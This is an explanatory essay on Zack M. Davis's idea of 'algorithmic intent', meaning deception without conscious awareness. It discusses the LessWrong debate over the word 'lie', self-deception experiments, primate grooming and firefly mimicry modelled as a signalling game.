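# Algorithmic intent: Zack M. Davis on deception without awareness

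## What the post argues

Algorithmic intent is the aim that a system's behaviour is optimized to achieve, whether or not the system is aware of it. The term comes from Zack M. Davis's *Algorithmic Intent* (2020), an essay about how to use words such as "intend", "deceive" and "defraud". In Davis's view, someone who misleads others while sincerely believing everything they say may well be deceiving them. The usual view is that such a person is mistaken, biased or careless, because people mostly reserve words like "deceive" for conscious intent, an aim that the agent is aware of having.

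Davis writes on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI, mostly about how words and categories work and how people use them to fool one another. The essay appeared there on 14 July 2020 with the subtitle "A Hansonian Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle". The quickest way to introduce its argument is to explain that subtitle.

### From zombies to intent

A zombie, in the philosophy of mind, is an imaginary creature that is identical to a person atom for atom and moves and talks as the person does, but has no experience. If such a creature is possible, consciousness must be something beyond physics. The argument against zombies starts from the fact that people talk about being conscious. They do so with physical mouths and keyboards, so the talk has physical causes. If consciousness is not one of those causes, then nothing anyone has said about being conscious has any connection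 with being conscious, which Davis calls absurd. If a non-physical consciousness does affect the brain, then some matter in the brain violates the laws of physics, and an instrument could in principle detect the violation. A creature without that effect would behave differently from the person, so it would not be a zombie.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, extended this argument to small changes in *The Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle*, published on 5 April 2008. Suppose a man says that flipping a switch will end your consciousness without affecting your brain. The flip does move your atoms, since a one-gram switch ten metres away exerts a gravitational pull of around 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres per second squared, but their ordinary thermal motion is far larger. Afterwards you will still talk about consciousness for almost exactly the same reasons as before. Consciousness is one of those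 reasons, so you should expect to still be conscious. Yudkowsky conceded that this version is weaker than the argument about exact duplicates, because it concerns what one should expect, not what is impossible.

Davis adapts Yudkowsky's argument about zombies, replacing consciousness with intent. Optimization steers the world into states that rank high by some standard and would otherwise be improbable. Davis argues that optimized behaviour must have intent among its causes, because a creature that kept choosing actions with high-ranking outcomes for no reason would be as miraculous as a zombie that discussed its inner life for no reason.

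The words "for no reason" matter because the cause of a resemblance can lie outside the performer. Davis grants that an engineer could build an unconscious chatbot to imitate the way conscious people talk, and that actors portray feelings they do not have. A commenter called Pattern took up this point, saying that a zombie with a necromancer behind it is still a zombie. The same applies to intent. Optimized behaviour shows that some selection process made certain behaviours more frequent because of their effects, but that process might have happened in the creature's own head, in a designer's, or over a million years of evolution. Davis's principle does not settle which, so one has to find out case by case.

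Davis limits the claim about intent to what an outside observer can see a system do. The post does not explain subjective experience, and Davis admits to still being confused by the "hard problem" of how any arrangement of matter could give rise to it.

### Sorting, and the marks of optimization

Davis uses sorting to show that a word for a human activity can also apply to a machine that intends nothing. A sorting process takes in a list and puts out the same items in order. People once did all of this by hand, and someone who had never met a computer might insist that the machine performs only "artificial sorting" because it just follows instructions, whereas a woman arranging her bookshelf intends the books to end up in order. She does work differently from quicksort, a standard sorting program. She reads the titles by eye, looks forward to finding her books more easily, and makes different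 comparisons. But she and the program both have to compare items and place them accordingly, and the same mathematics covers both. Any process that can only compare items two at a time needs, on average, something like n log n comparisons to sort n of them. Davis concludes that the computer really sorts, because a definition that left it out would discard this common ground and gain nothing.

Intent becomes visible when something interferes with the task. If someone scrambles the shelf while the woman is out of the room, she will notice when she comes back and sort it again. But if someone scrambles part of the list that quicksort has already processed, the program will finish and leave the list out of order, because no step checks whether the result is right.

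This test comes from Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020). Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting states towards a small set of target states, and keeps doing so despite disturbances on the way. Builders working on a house are an example, because if someone removes a wall overnight, they put it back in the morning. Another example is a program of Flint's that finds the square root of two by adjusting a guess x step by step to shrink (x² − 2)². If the guess is overwritten halfway through, the later steps move it back towards the answer.

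Davis also says we can think of something as an optimization process if we can predict its effects more easily by attributing goals to it than by simulating its inner workings. We can predict that the woman will have the shelf in alphabetical order by evening, even though we can't trace her neurons.

Robustness alone is far too broad a criterion. A ball rolling into a valley is an optimizing system by Flint's definition, since a nudge on the way down does not change where it comes to rest. So is a tree, which keeps growing after it loses a branch. Flint accepts both examples and sets aside the question of whether optimization requires intention. Davis cannot set it aside. Predictability from goals excludes the ball, because "the ball is trying to reach the bottom" predicts nothing that "balls roll downhill" does not.

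The commenter Viliam thought the definition was still too broad. Pale skin helps a person make vitamin D from weak sunlight, and Viliam asked whether a pale man who has never heard of vitamin D *intends* to get more of it. Viliam also asked whether it would count as robustness if the atmosphere changed and the man's distant descendants evolved a different colour. Another commenter, Said Achmiz, answered with the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Dennett contrasts it with the physical stance (predicting from physical make-up and the laws of physics) and the design stance (predicting from what a thing's parts are for). Achmiz proposed that algorithmic intent is the right description exactly when the intentional stance makes the account of the behaviour substantially shorter. It doesn't for skin colour,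 because a goal adds nothing once we have said what pigment does.

Achmiz's rule is good and probably close to what Davis had in mind. But it makes intent a matter of degree, and it may not easily fit some of the cases Davis wants to include. A predatory firefly's false mating signal, for example, evolved, as skin colour did, and whether mentioning goals shortens the description depends on how flexibly the firefly uses the signal.

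In *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), the LessWrong writer jbkjr treated being an agent as being reliably predictable from goals. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, replied that this leaves open why a system is predictable in that way, and therefore whether it will remain so in circumstances nobody has observed. jbkjr agreed that one needs further assumptions about the system's internal workings. The same limit applies to Davis's account, because an intent inferred from past behaviour is a forecast that can fail.

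### Hidden motives

The "Hansonian" in the subtitle refers to the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018) with Kevin Simler. They argue that people often act on hidden motives, goals that explain their behaviour better than the reasons they give and that they may not be aware of themselves. An observer can identify such a motive by looking at which goal the behaviour keeps achieving, including when new obstacles turn up. This doesn't require a model of the underlying psychology, which is usually unknown. Judged this way, intent doesn't have to be felt from the inside, so a hidden motive is not a contradiction in terms. Davis applies this approach to people, such as a father who loses his temper just when mildness is not getting him what he wants. The example from the book's first chapter is simpler because the animals in it give no reasons.

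Monkeys and apes pick dirt and parasites out of one another's fur. Hygiene explains part of this, since an animal can clean only about half of its own body and needs help with its back, face and head, according to Nat Eliason's notes on Simler and Hanson's book. Davis lists several facts that hygiene doesn't explain. Primates spend more time grooming than they need to stay clean, and they mostly groom others rather than themselves. Across species, grooming time correlates with the size of the social group, not the amount of hair. Simler and Hanson add that high-ranking animals receive more grooming than low-ranking ones. These facts make more sense if grooming also builds alliances. Grooming then works as a signal, something a sender can vary and a receiver can detect and act on, and it is credible because it takes time.

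The fact that primates mostly groom others is weak evidence by itself, because an animal cannot reach much of its own body. *Market Powers Predict Reciprocal Grooming in Golden Snub-Nosed Monkeys* makes the more careful claim that removing parasites explains the grooming of places an animal cannot easily reach, but does not satisfactorily explain the grooming of places it can.

The comparison across species is the most striking item on the list and also the shakiest. It goes back to Robin Dunbar, who found in 1991 that grooming in 44 species of free-living primates correlated with group size but not body size. (The hair in Davis's version and the fur in the book's seem to be glosses on body size.) Even in those data, the monkeys of the Americas seemed to be an exception. Grueter, Bissonnette and colleagues (2013), in *Grooming and group cohesion in primates*, then compared 74 wild species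 and found that group size did not predict grooming time, either across species or in separate analyses within populations of 17 species. Living on the ground did, which they took as a sign of hygienic need, since animals on the ground meet more parasites and dirt. Dunbar and Lehmann (2013), in *Grooming and social cohesion in primates*, replied that the result confounded ground-living with other aspects of social life and that the study also had sampling problems.

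Jaeggi, Kramer and colleagues (2017) revisited the question with 69 species in *Human Grooming in Comparative Perspective*. Ground-living was again the dominant predictor, and group size contributed little. They also noted that ground-living species tend to live in larger groups, so either factor can mask the other depending on the sample, and they did not try to settle the dispute. *How can we use social network analysis to better understand Chimpanzee and Gorilla sociality and communication?*, a 2025 review, still states the older view that grooming time increases with group size.

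Davis's example still holds in part. Grueter and colleagues accept that grooming evolved for hygiene and later took on an important social function in many primates; they disagree with Dunbar about what explains the differences between species. Jaeggi and colleagues describe how the change could have come about. Grooming releases endorphins and oxytocin, which make it rewarding to give and to receive, and once animals wanted it, they could trade it for food or for support in a fight. None of this requires a monkey to have an alliance in mind. But the group-size correlation doesn't support as much as Davis and the book claim, and the dispute is a warning about the method. Asking which goal a behaviour serves gives a hypothesis, but a rival goal, in this case cleanliness, may predict some of the data better.

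### New senses for old words

A monkey does not intend to make allies if intending means what the woman does at her bookshelf, but a short word for whatever makes its behaviour look so purposeful would be useful. Davis borrows a solution from Jessica Taylor, another LessWrong writer. A child who has seen water and ice, but does not know that one turns into the other, learns something new from the sentence "Ice is a form of water." From then on, "water" has a narrow sense, as in "water is a liquid", and a wide one that includes ice. Speakers can use both as long as they make clear which they mean when confusing the two could mislead.

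Davis uses "algorithmic" to mark the wide sense. Algorithmic honesty is sending signals selected because they make receivers' beliefs more accurate, and algorithmic deception is sending signals selected because they make those beliefs less accurate. Fraud is deception that moves resources to the sender. These definitions depend on why a signal was selected and don't require awareness. A forecaster who gets tomorrow's weather wrong misleads people, but the forecast wasn't selected because it would mislead them, so it is only a mistake. By the same reasoning, a true statement can be deceptive if it was selected over other statements because listeners draw a false conclusion from it.

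The water analogy has a gap. People can watch water freeze, so the wide sense of "water", which includes ice, rests on a discovery about what ice is. A similar basis for the wide sense of "intent" would be a discovery that conscious and unconscious aims are the same kind of thing underneath, but Davis argues only that they have the same kind of effect.

Davis also doesn't quite settle which sense should get the unqualified word. Davis offers the adjective "algorithmic" to prevent confusion, but rejects prefixes such as "quasi-" and wants to call the firefly deceptive without qualification. Davis's reason is that the wide senses are often more useful for understanding the world than the narrow ones, which people invented for dealing with other people.

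This rests on a general criterion for judging words. Davis ends the essay by declaring that an aspiring rationalist may care only about which descriptions shorten the message needed to describe what one observes, even if, as Davis thinks plausible, talk of unconscious deceit would fill a community with accusations. The idea comes from information theory. Stating a hypothesis takes some words, but the whole message gets shorter if the hypothesis saves more words than that in describing the data. For example, "Grooming serves alliances" removes the need to list separately the extra hours and the attention to high-ranking animals. But the saving comes from positing a goal, and a biologist who says that grooming has a social *function* saves just as many words without mentioning intent.

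The commenter gjm objected to the criterion itself, arguing that brevity is only one virtue of a definition. If it were the only one, we ought to strip all the redundancy out of our language, which would make it harder to learn and make each mistake more damaging. The commenter added that Davis had not shown that the new usage *is* briefer. And because most talk of intent concerns humans, gjm argued, a convention that is clearer about other things but less clear about people is not obviously an improvement.

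This last objection depends on which meaning of "intent" lets people use fewer words overall. If the bare word means conscious intent, speakers need an extra adjective for the wide sense, and if it has the wide sense, they need one to specify conscious intent. Which convention is shorter depends on how often people need each sense, and Davis gives no estimate. Pattern remarked that "hidden motives" was a shorter and better name to begin with. Davis was too busy to answer most of gjm's comment at the time.

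Davis gave a fuller defence in 2021, in a much longer essay on why people choose unnatural categories. It starts with a number picked at random from 1 to 8. One person will tell you whether the number is odd or even, and another whether it is low (1 to 4) or high (5 to 8). Each answer rules out half the possibilities, so each carries exactly one bit of information. But if you have to guess the number and want to come close, knowing whether it is low or high helps much more. The expected squared error of your best guess is 5.25 with no help, 5 if you know odd or even, and 1.25 if you know low or high. Closeness of prediction therefore distinguishes two classifications that carry the same amount of information. This is a better criterion than the one in the 2020 essay, which was simply a matter of short messages.

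Davis then imagines a factory that separates blue egg-shaped objects, which contain vanadium, from red cubes, which do not. Sensible categories cut the expected squared error in predicting an object's features from about 13.63 to 1.38, while categories with contorted boundaries cut it only to about 4.12. The engineer who programs the sorting machine might still prefer the contorted categories if the factory pays its supplier two dollars for each egg and one for each cube, and the engineer has a stake in the supplier. Stretching the egg category would then bring in more money but make other people's predictions less accurate, and Davis considers the choice deceptive to the extent that it makes this trade.

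In the later essay, Davis concedes part of gjm's argument. Values do shape the best categories, but only because what people want determines which features are worth predicting. Davis also allows that a distorting word might be the right one to use when the stakes are high enough, but maintains that it still loses accuracy. In discussion afterwards, Davis called squared error a fairly ad hoc measure. None of this answers gjm's empirical question about frequency. For people who talk mostly about other people, the wide sense of "deceive" is worth having only if treating someone who misleads without awareness as a deceiver predicts what that person does next better than treating them as honestly mistaken.

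## People who mislead without knowing it

Davis's model of an honest mistake is forgetting to carry the one when adding 143 and 28, and so getting 161. Nobody has a plausible reason to want 161, and someone told about the missing one will say "oops" and get it right the second time. Tired people make more of these slips, but the slips don't push events in any particular direction. You can't use what someone wants to predict which wrong number they will write, or infer what they want from the number they wrote.

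Davis contrasts the slip with three cases in which someone does something convenient without, apparently, meaning to.

### The father, the gamer and the cook

A father is trying to talk to his unruly teenage son using nonviolent communication, which means stating his feelings and needs calmly and without blame. He sincerely wants this to work, but he is afraid he will lose control and start making threats. Davis points out that he is likely to lose control just when calm talk isn't getting him what he wants. Anger is useful then, because an angry person threatens others with consequences unless they give more weight to what he wants.

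The timing suggests intent but doesn't establish it, because a man who is thwarted might shout out of frustration even if shouting never got him anything. Davis gave a way to tell these explanations apart in a 2023 comment on a post by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Soares had seen communities argue about whether people who harmed them meant to, and advised them to look at patterns of harm instead, since harmful people often have no explicit malice. Davis replied that claims about algorithmic intent are predictions about how behaviour responds to interventions. If a mistake stops once someone corrects it, it was probably honest, but if it continues despite correction and keeps turning out to the person's advantage, it is probably intentional in the algorithmic sense.

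The father's family could run this test if the son stopped giving in to shouting for months. If the father shouts because it works, he would probably shout less, perhaps after a few weeks of shouting more. If he shouts only from frustration, he would probably carry on, because he would get his way less often. It would also help to know whether he loses his temper with his boss as easily as with his son.

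Davis then made the test harder to apply. When the discussion turned to tantrums, which often don't help the person throwing them, Davis answered that a reputation for making a fuss can still be useful, and that if tantrums fail in a modern workplace, they probably worked for our ancestors. That may be true, but if the father's anger counts as intentional because anger was useful in the distant past, nothing he does now can count against the claim. An accuser should therefore say in advance which selection process they mean. If the father learned his anger from his son's reactions, it should fade when those reactions change, but it may not if it evolved.

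The father may also not be deceiving anyone, since his threats are open. If anything misleads the son, it is the explanation "I lost control", which makes the anger sound like an accident.

Caravelle, a LessWrong commenter, found a loophole in an online game, used it, and was outraged when the administrators called this cheating. Caravelle later remembered having told teammates, when first finding the loophole, not to mention it to the administrators. Caravelle had no reason to say that unless the administrators would object. Yet when accused, Caravelle sincerely protested that nobody could have known.

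The evidence here is Caravelle's instruction to the teammates. Caravelle eventually remembered and admitted it, much as people do after an arithmetic slip, so would probably have passed the correction test alone. The case is also partly conscious, because the request for silence was deliberate concealment and Caravelle became sincere only by forgetting it. Caravelle may have forgotten because a denial is more convincing from someone who believes it, or it may have been ordinary forgetting. To decide, one would need to know whether Caravelle forgets incriminating facts more often than harmless ones.

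In the third case, Davis is making a cake with someone and feels self-conscious about knowing little about baking. The other person asks, "Why did you just add an eighth-cup of vanilla?" Davis hears "Did you just add" and says yes. A moment later Davis realises what the question was but doesn't correct the answer, and the other person lets it go. Davis grants that slow hearing might explain this, but finds it "awfully convenient".

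A single mishearing isn't enough to support that suspicion. If people honestly mishear one question in fifty, someone who has faced fifty awkward questions will probably have misheard at least one by chance, and will remember it because it was convenient. Repeating the question wouldn't help much, because that would correct an honest mishearing and a motivated one alike. To tell them apart, one would have to ask many awkward and neutral questions, all equally clearly, and see whether the person mishears the awkward ones more often. What the cook did next is easier to judge, because the cook knew by then what the question had been and consciously chose to keep quiet.

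### Does it help to believe your own story?

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better, since someone who believes a falsehood won't show signs of lying. Davis accepts a version of this. Lying may take more effort than honesty because the liar has to keep track of two accounts of the world, a true one for private use and a false one for the victims. But Davis worries that "in order to" suggests that something in the mind plans the deception, when conflict between parts of the mind might be enough to produce it.

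Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested Trivers's idea on 288 people in Munich. Each had ten minutes for 15 pattern puzzles from an intelligence test, and the experimenters ranked each person's score within a group of four. Half the participants then learned that they could later earn €15 by convincing "employers", face to face, that they had come in the top two of their group. The other half heard nothing about this. Everyone then stated privately how likely they thought it was that they had come in the top two, under a payment scheme that made truthful answers the most profitable.

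Half of all participants come in the top two, so accurate answers would average 50 per cent. The control group averaged 57.8 per cent, and the people who expected to persuade someone averaged 62.0. That difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, where the threshold is 0.05), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out one member of the control group who had answered 5 per cent. But when they repeated the experiment with 400 new participants, the gap was larger, at 60.8 per cent against the control group's 54.4 (p = 0.006).

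The next stage tested whether confidence persuades. Each contestant saw a ball drawn from an urn. For those in the top two, the urn held 15 black balls and 5 red ones, and for the others it held the reverse. The colour was informative but wrong about a quarter of the time, so chance made some people more or less confident. Each contestant then met four employers and told them, in one sentence, the probability that he or she had come in the top two. Among contestants who had done equally well, a black ball raised the employers' estimates by 5.65 percentage points. Each extra point of private confidence raised their estimates by about 0.32 points, or 0.29 after allowing for the number the contestant said aloud. Employers therefore seem to have picked up something from the face or voice.

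In a third of the sessions, the employers first took a short tutorial on spotting lies, and confidence then brought no detectable benefit. The researchers drew no conclusion from this result because a randomization error had left very few contestants in those sessions with a misleading ball.

These errors differ from 161 in the way Davis's account requires. Knowing what the contestants wanted would have let you predict the direction of their mistakes, even though their answers were private and they were paid for accuracy. But the effect is a small shift in an average, so nobody can tell which contestants were self-deceived. The experiment also measured the two steps separately, because the confidence that won over the employers came from a random ball. Multiplying the 4.2-point rise in confidence by 0.32 suggests that self-deception itself gained a contestant about 1.3 points. The contestants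 also revised their beliefs a good deal when they saw the ball.

Later work mostly agrees. In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) paid some participants for accurate beliefs about their test results and others for convincing a group that they had done well. The persuaders were more likely to overestimate themselves, and the extra confidence made them more persuasive. When participants could look for information about their results, they searched in ways that brought more good news. People can therefore end up with a false belief because of where they choose to look, without telling themselves a lie.

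Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied debaters at international competitions, where the organizers assign sides at random. Debaters came to believe the facts that favoured their side and grew more confident in its position. The effects were smaller than in the laboratory, but they persisted after an hour of argument with the other side and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. This persistence is closer to the resistance Davis describes.

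A simpler explanation for the debaters, though, is that people who spend time thinking up arguments for one side have heard more arguments for that side. Zhang and Rand (2024) tested this in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People* by comparing people paid to write persuasive messages on a social issue with people paid only to summarize the arguments for one side of it. If summarizing changes beliefs as much as persuading does, a wish to persuade isn't needed to explain the change. They state their conclusion in the title of the published paper, *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception* (2025). This explanation is less convincing for the Munich experiment, where contestants stated their beliefs before they had to argue for a side, although they may have begun rehearsing arguments in their heads.

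Direct evidence about correction is thinner. *Self-deception Beyond Speculation* (Moldoveanu and Visu-Petra, 2025), a review of the field, describes a common experiment in which some people take a test with the answers printed at the end. Several groups have found that these people then predict higher scores on a second test, without answers, than people who never had the answers. *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* (2015) examines what happens next. As its title indicates, the inflated view fades slowly and returns quickly, unlike an arithmetic slip. Still, someone who has just read an answer may sincerely feel they knew it all along, so the inflated prediction needn't begin as self-flattery.

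None of these experiments shows that anyone decided to be fooled. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether self-deception is intentional. Some divide the mind into a part that deceives and a part that is deceived, while Alfred Mele argues that self-deception is just motivated, biased judgement with no inner deceiver. Davis's algorithmic intent is compatible with either view. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) notes that philosophers also disagree about whether self-deceivers are morally responsible, which matters a great deal when people use words like "lie".

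### The dispute over "lie"

Jessica Taylor, whose example of ice and water Davis used, argued in a 2019 essay that competition for funding and fear of rivals were pushing people to predict dates for human-level AI that were too early. She called the result a scam, whether or not the people involved believed their predictions. In the comments she said she didn't know how conscious Bernie Madoff was of lying, but that he still ran a pyramid scheme.

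Her example is less convincing now. Six years later, a commenter who had been sceptical about AI wrote that the boosters had been right about where things were heading, whatever their incentives. A motive for saying something doesn't make it false, so an accusation of algorithmic deception needs evidence about accuracy as well as motive.

In *Against Lie Inflation* (2019), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander proposed keeping "lie" for statements that the speaker knows to be false. He argued that everyone reasons with some bias, so if bias counts as lying, it becomes hard to say who isn't a liar. People will listen to a suggestion that they are biased, but they get angry and stop listening when someone calls them liars. Counting bias as lying also lets an accuser prove that someone is biased and then treat them as though they had knowingly lied.

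Davis agreed that a word covering everything would be useless, but didn't think Taylor had stretched the word that far. Davis called the anger irrelevant to where the boundary of "lying" belongs. If a man called Elijah would be furious to hear that he had lied, that is a reason not to tell him, but it isn't evidence that he didn't lie. The narrow definition can be abused too, because a guilty person can use it to deny lying. Davis quoted a LessWrong writer, Ruby Bloom, whose colleagues routinely told clients that a product already had features it lacked. Bloom thought they also lied to themselves about lying.

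Alexander answered that a definition is a choice, so we can judge it by its consequences, even though we can't judge facts that way. If many programmers will forget a semicolon and crash their programs, it makes sense to design a language that doesn't need one. He thought we should likewise define words so that misusing them does little damage. English has two short labels, "lie" and "not a lie", for three situations: knowing deception, unknowing deception and honesty. Alexander would group unknowing deception with honesty because most speakers do, and because we already have the word "bias" for it. He also doubted that knowing lies are rare, since guilty criminals tell many of them.

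I think both are partly right would be the polite verdict, but the two halves of Alexander's case deserve different answers.

 

Davis's reply answers the point about anger but not the one about misunderstanding. In the same discussion, Davis observed that you can't make people safer by refusing to call things dangers because the word frightens them. But Davis also accepted that inconvenience to programmers is a legitimate reason for choosing one rule over another. If most listeners take "liar" to mean someone who knows better, using it more widely will make their beliefs less accurate, and Davis cares about accuracy.

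In practice the two positions were similar. Davis also disapproved of the wide use of "lie", "fraud" and "scam" where intent is hard to establish, and preferred words like "motivated", "misleading" and "distorted". But Davis didn't want to police writers who chose differently, or to excuse motivated reasoning as an ordinary failing. Unlike a simple mistake, motivated reasoning responds to incentives, including blame.

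### Whom to blame more

Taylor worried mainly that if people blame only conscious deceit, those who conveniently forget or avoid examining their own motives can deceive without blame, which gives everyone a reason to know themselves less well. She had first written of discouraging conscious intent "more" than unconscious intent, but corrected the wording after Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, pointed out that less blame is not the same as none.

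Wei Dai then gave four reasons for discouraging conscious deception more strongly. The first is that a conscious deceiver can put more thought and resources into the lie, so it can grow bigger and do more harm. Taylor agreed.

The second is that conscious liars approve of what they are doing and will need stronger discouragement, while a quiet word may be enough for someone who hadn't noticed. Taylor thought this was generally false. She said that people who deceive unconsciously almost always keep doing it, because not lying to yourself takes work, and that a conscious liar can also stop after a quiet word if that is more convenient. The little evidence on how people respond to correction, from the debaters and the test-takers, leans towards Taylor's view.

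Wei Dai's third reason is that conscious lies are harder to detect, because the liar tries to make them look true, and offences that are harder to detect should be punished more heavily. Taylor replied that conscious liars often give themselves away by seeming nervous or answering slowly, while self-deceivers feel safe. The Munich experiment gives her some support, since contestants' real confidence helped persuade employers, beyond the effect of what they said. But the contestants spoke only one scripted sentence, so a practised liar had little chance to use their skill.

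Wei Dai argued that unconscious deception is hard to tell from innocent error, so anyone who punishes it will punish innocent people and make enemies. Taylor called this irrelevant, because no fair procedure can reliably separate conscious from unconscious deceit either. That doesn't answer Wei Dai's objection, because the difficulty of separating the two kinds of deceit does nothing to protect people who made honest errors. Some commenters preferred the legal standard of what a person "should have known", which avoids the question of what was in their mind.

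Wei Dai also tried the practice under discussion, suggesting that Taylor might have made her error about blame from an unconscious motive to help her side of the argument. Taylor said this was probably correct. Another participant was surprised that she welcomed such remarks, and said that they can undercut someone in an argument and favour whoever is more charismatic. Taylor replied that "you're rationalizing" is not an argument without evidence, but that people can't understand the world if they aren't allowed to discuss mental states. She didn't want to shame anyone, and favoured being clear about what happened and then forgiving it.

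### Being allowed to care

By 2020 Davis had conceded much of the social objection, including that accusations of unconscious deceit are hard to refute. Someone called a liar can protest that they believe what they said, but the accuser can reply that they meant an *algorithmic* liar. The correction test offers some protection, but only when the behaviour repeats. The cook could never clear their name, but the father's family could use the test to check an accusation against him over a few months.

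Davis closes by saying that a rationalist is "not allowed to care" about such harm. The commenter romeostevensit read this as sarcasm, but gjm doubted it because Davis had defended similar views elsewhere without obvious irony. NancyLebovitz thought the new usage would do little extra damage because people arguing about politics already assume the worst about others' motives.

Nathaniel Monson, commenting some years later, rejected the rule itself. Monson wrote that rationalists may care about anything they like, provided they are honest with themselves about which description is shorter, what they value and what they are trading away. If a gunman will shoot you unless you say you are a yellow dinosaur named Timothy, you can say so without believing it. Likewise, someone who values a community can use a longer, gentler description in public without making their own beliefs less accurate.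 Monson admitted that this might leave the rest of the community less well informed, but added that the shortest description could do that too.

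## A firefly and a reporting program that mislead

It is hard to tell whether a person's error had anything to do with convenience. Davis's firefly is easier to judge because it eats the males it attracts, so there is little doubt about what its flashes achieve. Fireflies have no language in which to plan a trick, but Davis calls the flash deceptive because it evolved through males mistaking it for the answer of a female of their own species.

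### How Photuris females hunt

In many fireflies, the male flashes his species' pattern as he flies, and a perched female answers after a characteristic delay. Naturalists knew that females of the genus *Photuris* ate other fireflies, because a mixed group left in a jar overnight was often reduced to one *Photuris* female and some fragments. But nobody had seen them lure their prey until the entomologist James Lloyd published *Aggressive Mimicry in Photuris* (1965). Lloyd was searching for females of another genus, *Photinus*, by imitating the males with a flashlight, and on five occasions *Photuris* females answered him. One in Virginia flashed 5.5 seconds after his signal, which is the delay of *Photinus ignitus* females. Another, in Illinois, waited 2.2 seconds, as *Photinus pyralis* females do.

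In Florida, Lloyd watched one female for half an hour while she answered twelve passing *Photinus* males. She dimmed her flashes as they came closer. The last male landed about seven centimetres away, and a few flashes later Lloyd found her holding and chewing him. Lloyd had failed to attract males of another species until he copied a *Photuris* female's reply with his flashlight. Several then came, so the reply alone was enough to attract them.

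Lloyd couldn't yet say whether one kind of *Photuris* could imitate several kinds of prey, but his later flashlight tests suggested that it could. According to Time's *Fireflies Fatales*, when he switched from one species' male flash pattern to another's, the female often switched to the matching reply. A female could imitate at least three species, though not always perfectly.

This mimicry may rely on a simpler mechanism than a repertoire of separate disguises. In *Flash behavior of female Photuris versicolor fireflies*, Vencl, Blasko and Carlson (1994) presented females with simulated male flash patterns before and after mating. Unmated females preferred to answer the patterns of their own species, and mated females answered those of other species more often. But the delays before their answers varied from one female to the next and corresponded poorly to those of the fireflies living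 around them. Vencl and colleagues concluded that a female probably times her flashes to any rhythmic pattern and has no separate reply for each prey.

*Photuris lugubris* females usually fail to catch the males they hunt. In *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males*, Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues (2024) report 92 observations of females hunting in a Mexican forest, only nine of which ended in a capture. The males often stayed in the air for minutes, exchanging signals with the female from less than a metre away, whereas they fly straight to females of their own species.

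### The flash in a signalling model

Davis turned the story into a model in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* (2020), written after the essay on intent. The model is a sender–receiver game, a framework that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. The sender observes the state of the world and chooses a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and uses it to predict the state or choose an action. The signals mean nothing at first. If both players gain when the receiver is right, they settle into a convention, and the signals come to carry information. If the sender gains only when the receiver is wrong, no convention forms, because the sender benefits from breaking any pattern the receiver could use.

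In such a game, the meaning of a signal is just the change it makes to the receiver's probabilities, which depends on when senders use it. That makes lying hard to define. Suppose I say "dog" five times, pointing to a dog four times and to a tree once. A child could conclude that I sometimes lie, or that "dog" means "80 per cent likely to be a dog" and I have never lied.

In Davis's first attempt at a definition, a signal is deceptive if it lowers the probability the receiver assigns to the true state and benefits the sender. The sender doesn't need feelings to benefit. "Benefit" means that signals with higher rewards become more frequent, so the misleading is systematic rather than a one-off accident.

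Davis applies this to an imaginary prey species, *P. rey*, and its predator, *P. redator*. A *P. rey* firefly enters a new part of the forest, which may contain a mate, a predator or nothing of interest.

| What the prey knows | Mate | Predator | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flash yet | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Flash, when only mates flash | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flash, once the prey has adapted to mimics | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

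At first only mates flash, so a flash makes the prey certain that a mate is there. Then a mutant predator imitates the signal. When the prey sees this flash, the probability it assigns to a predator being there drops from 1/6 to 0, although a predator is present, and the predator gets a meal. Both conditions hold, so the flash is deceptive.

Over many generations, the prey adapts to both mates and predators flashing. A flash now rules out "nothing", which leaves probabilities of 1/3 for a mate and 1/6 for a predator. Dividing each by their sum, 1/2, gives 2/3 and 1/3. So when a predator flashes, the prey's belief in the true state rises from 1/6 to 1/3. By the first definition, the flash is no longer deceptive, even though the predator behaves exactly as before and still eats the fireflies that come.

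The males' hesitation in Mexico suggests that real prey have at least partly adapted. They may even detect some difference between the two kinds of flash, which the model leaves out.

### Is the adapted prey still deceived?

In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* (2019), the philosophers Don Fallis and Peter J. Lewis accepted the odd result. They compared the flash to a shell game with a ball under one of three cups. If you turn over the third cup and find it empty, your probabilities go from a third each to a half, a half and zero. Your probability for the other empty cup has gone up, but you have learned something and nobody has misled you. The predator's flash likewise removes one false possibility and leaves the odds between the other two unchanged, at two to one. Fallis and Lewis called this sneaky but not deceptive.

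Fallis and Lewis later changed their position. In *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021), they described mimicry as a prototypical example of animal deception and proposed a new account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead the receiver.

Davis preferred the answer in Skyrms and Barrett's *Propositional content in signals* (2019), which separates a signal's meaning from the information it carries. The meaning comes only from encounters in which sender and receiver want the same thing. The word "wolf" doesn't come to mean "a wolf or a bored boy", however often the boy cries it. A male firefly and a receptive female of his species share an interest in finding each other, so the flash means "I am a receptive *Photinus* female" and is false when a *Photuris* sends it. Davis compares a lie to a hole, which can't exist without some material to be a hole in. Skyrms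 and Barrett admit that their method assigns no meaning where sender and receiver never share an interest. Jonathan Birch's *Propositional content in signalling systems* (2014) instead takes the meaning from the nearest stable arrangement in which each state has its own signal.

These proposals explain how the flash can be false, but they don't quite explain how it deceives the adapted prey. The prey already treats the flash as having a one-in-three chance of coming from a predator, so it doesn't take the signal at face value.

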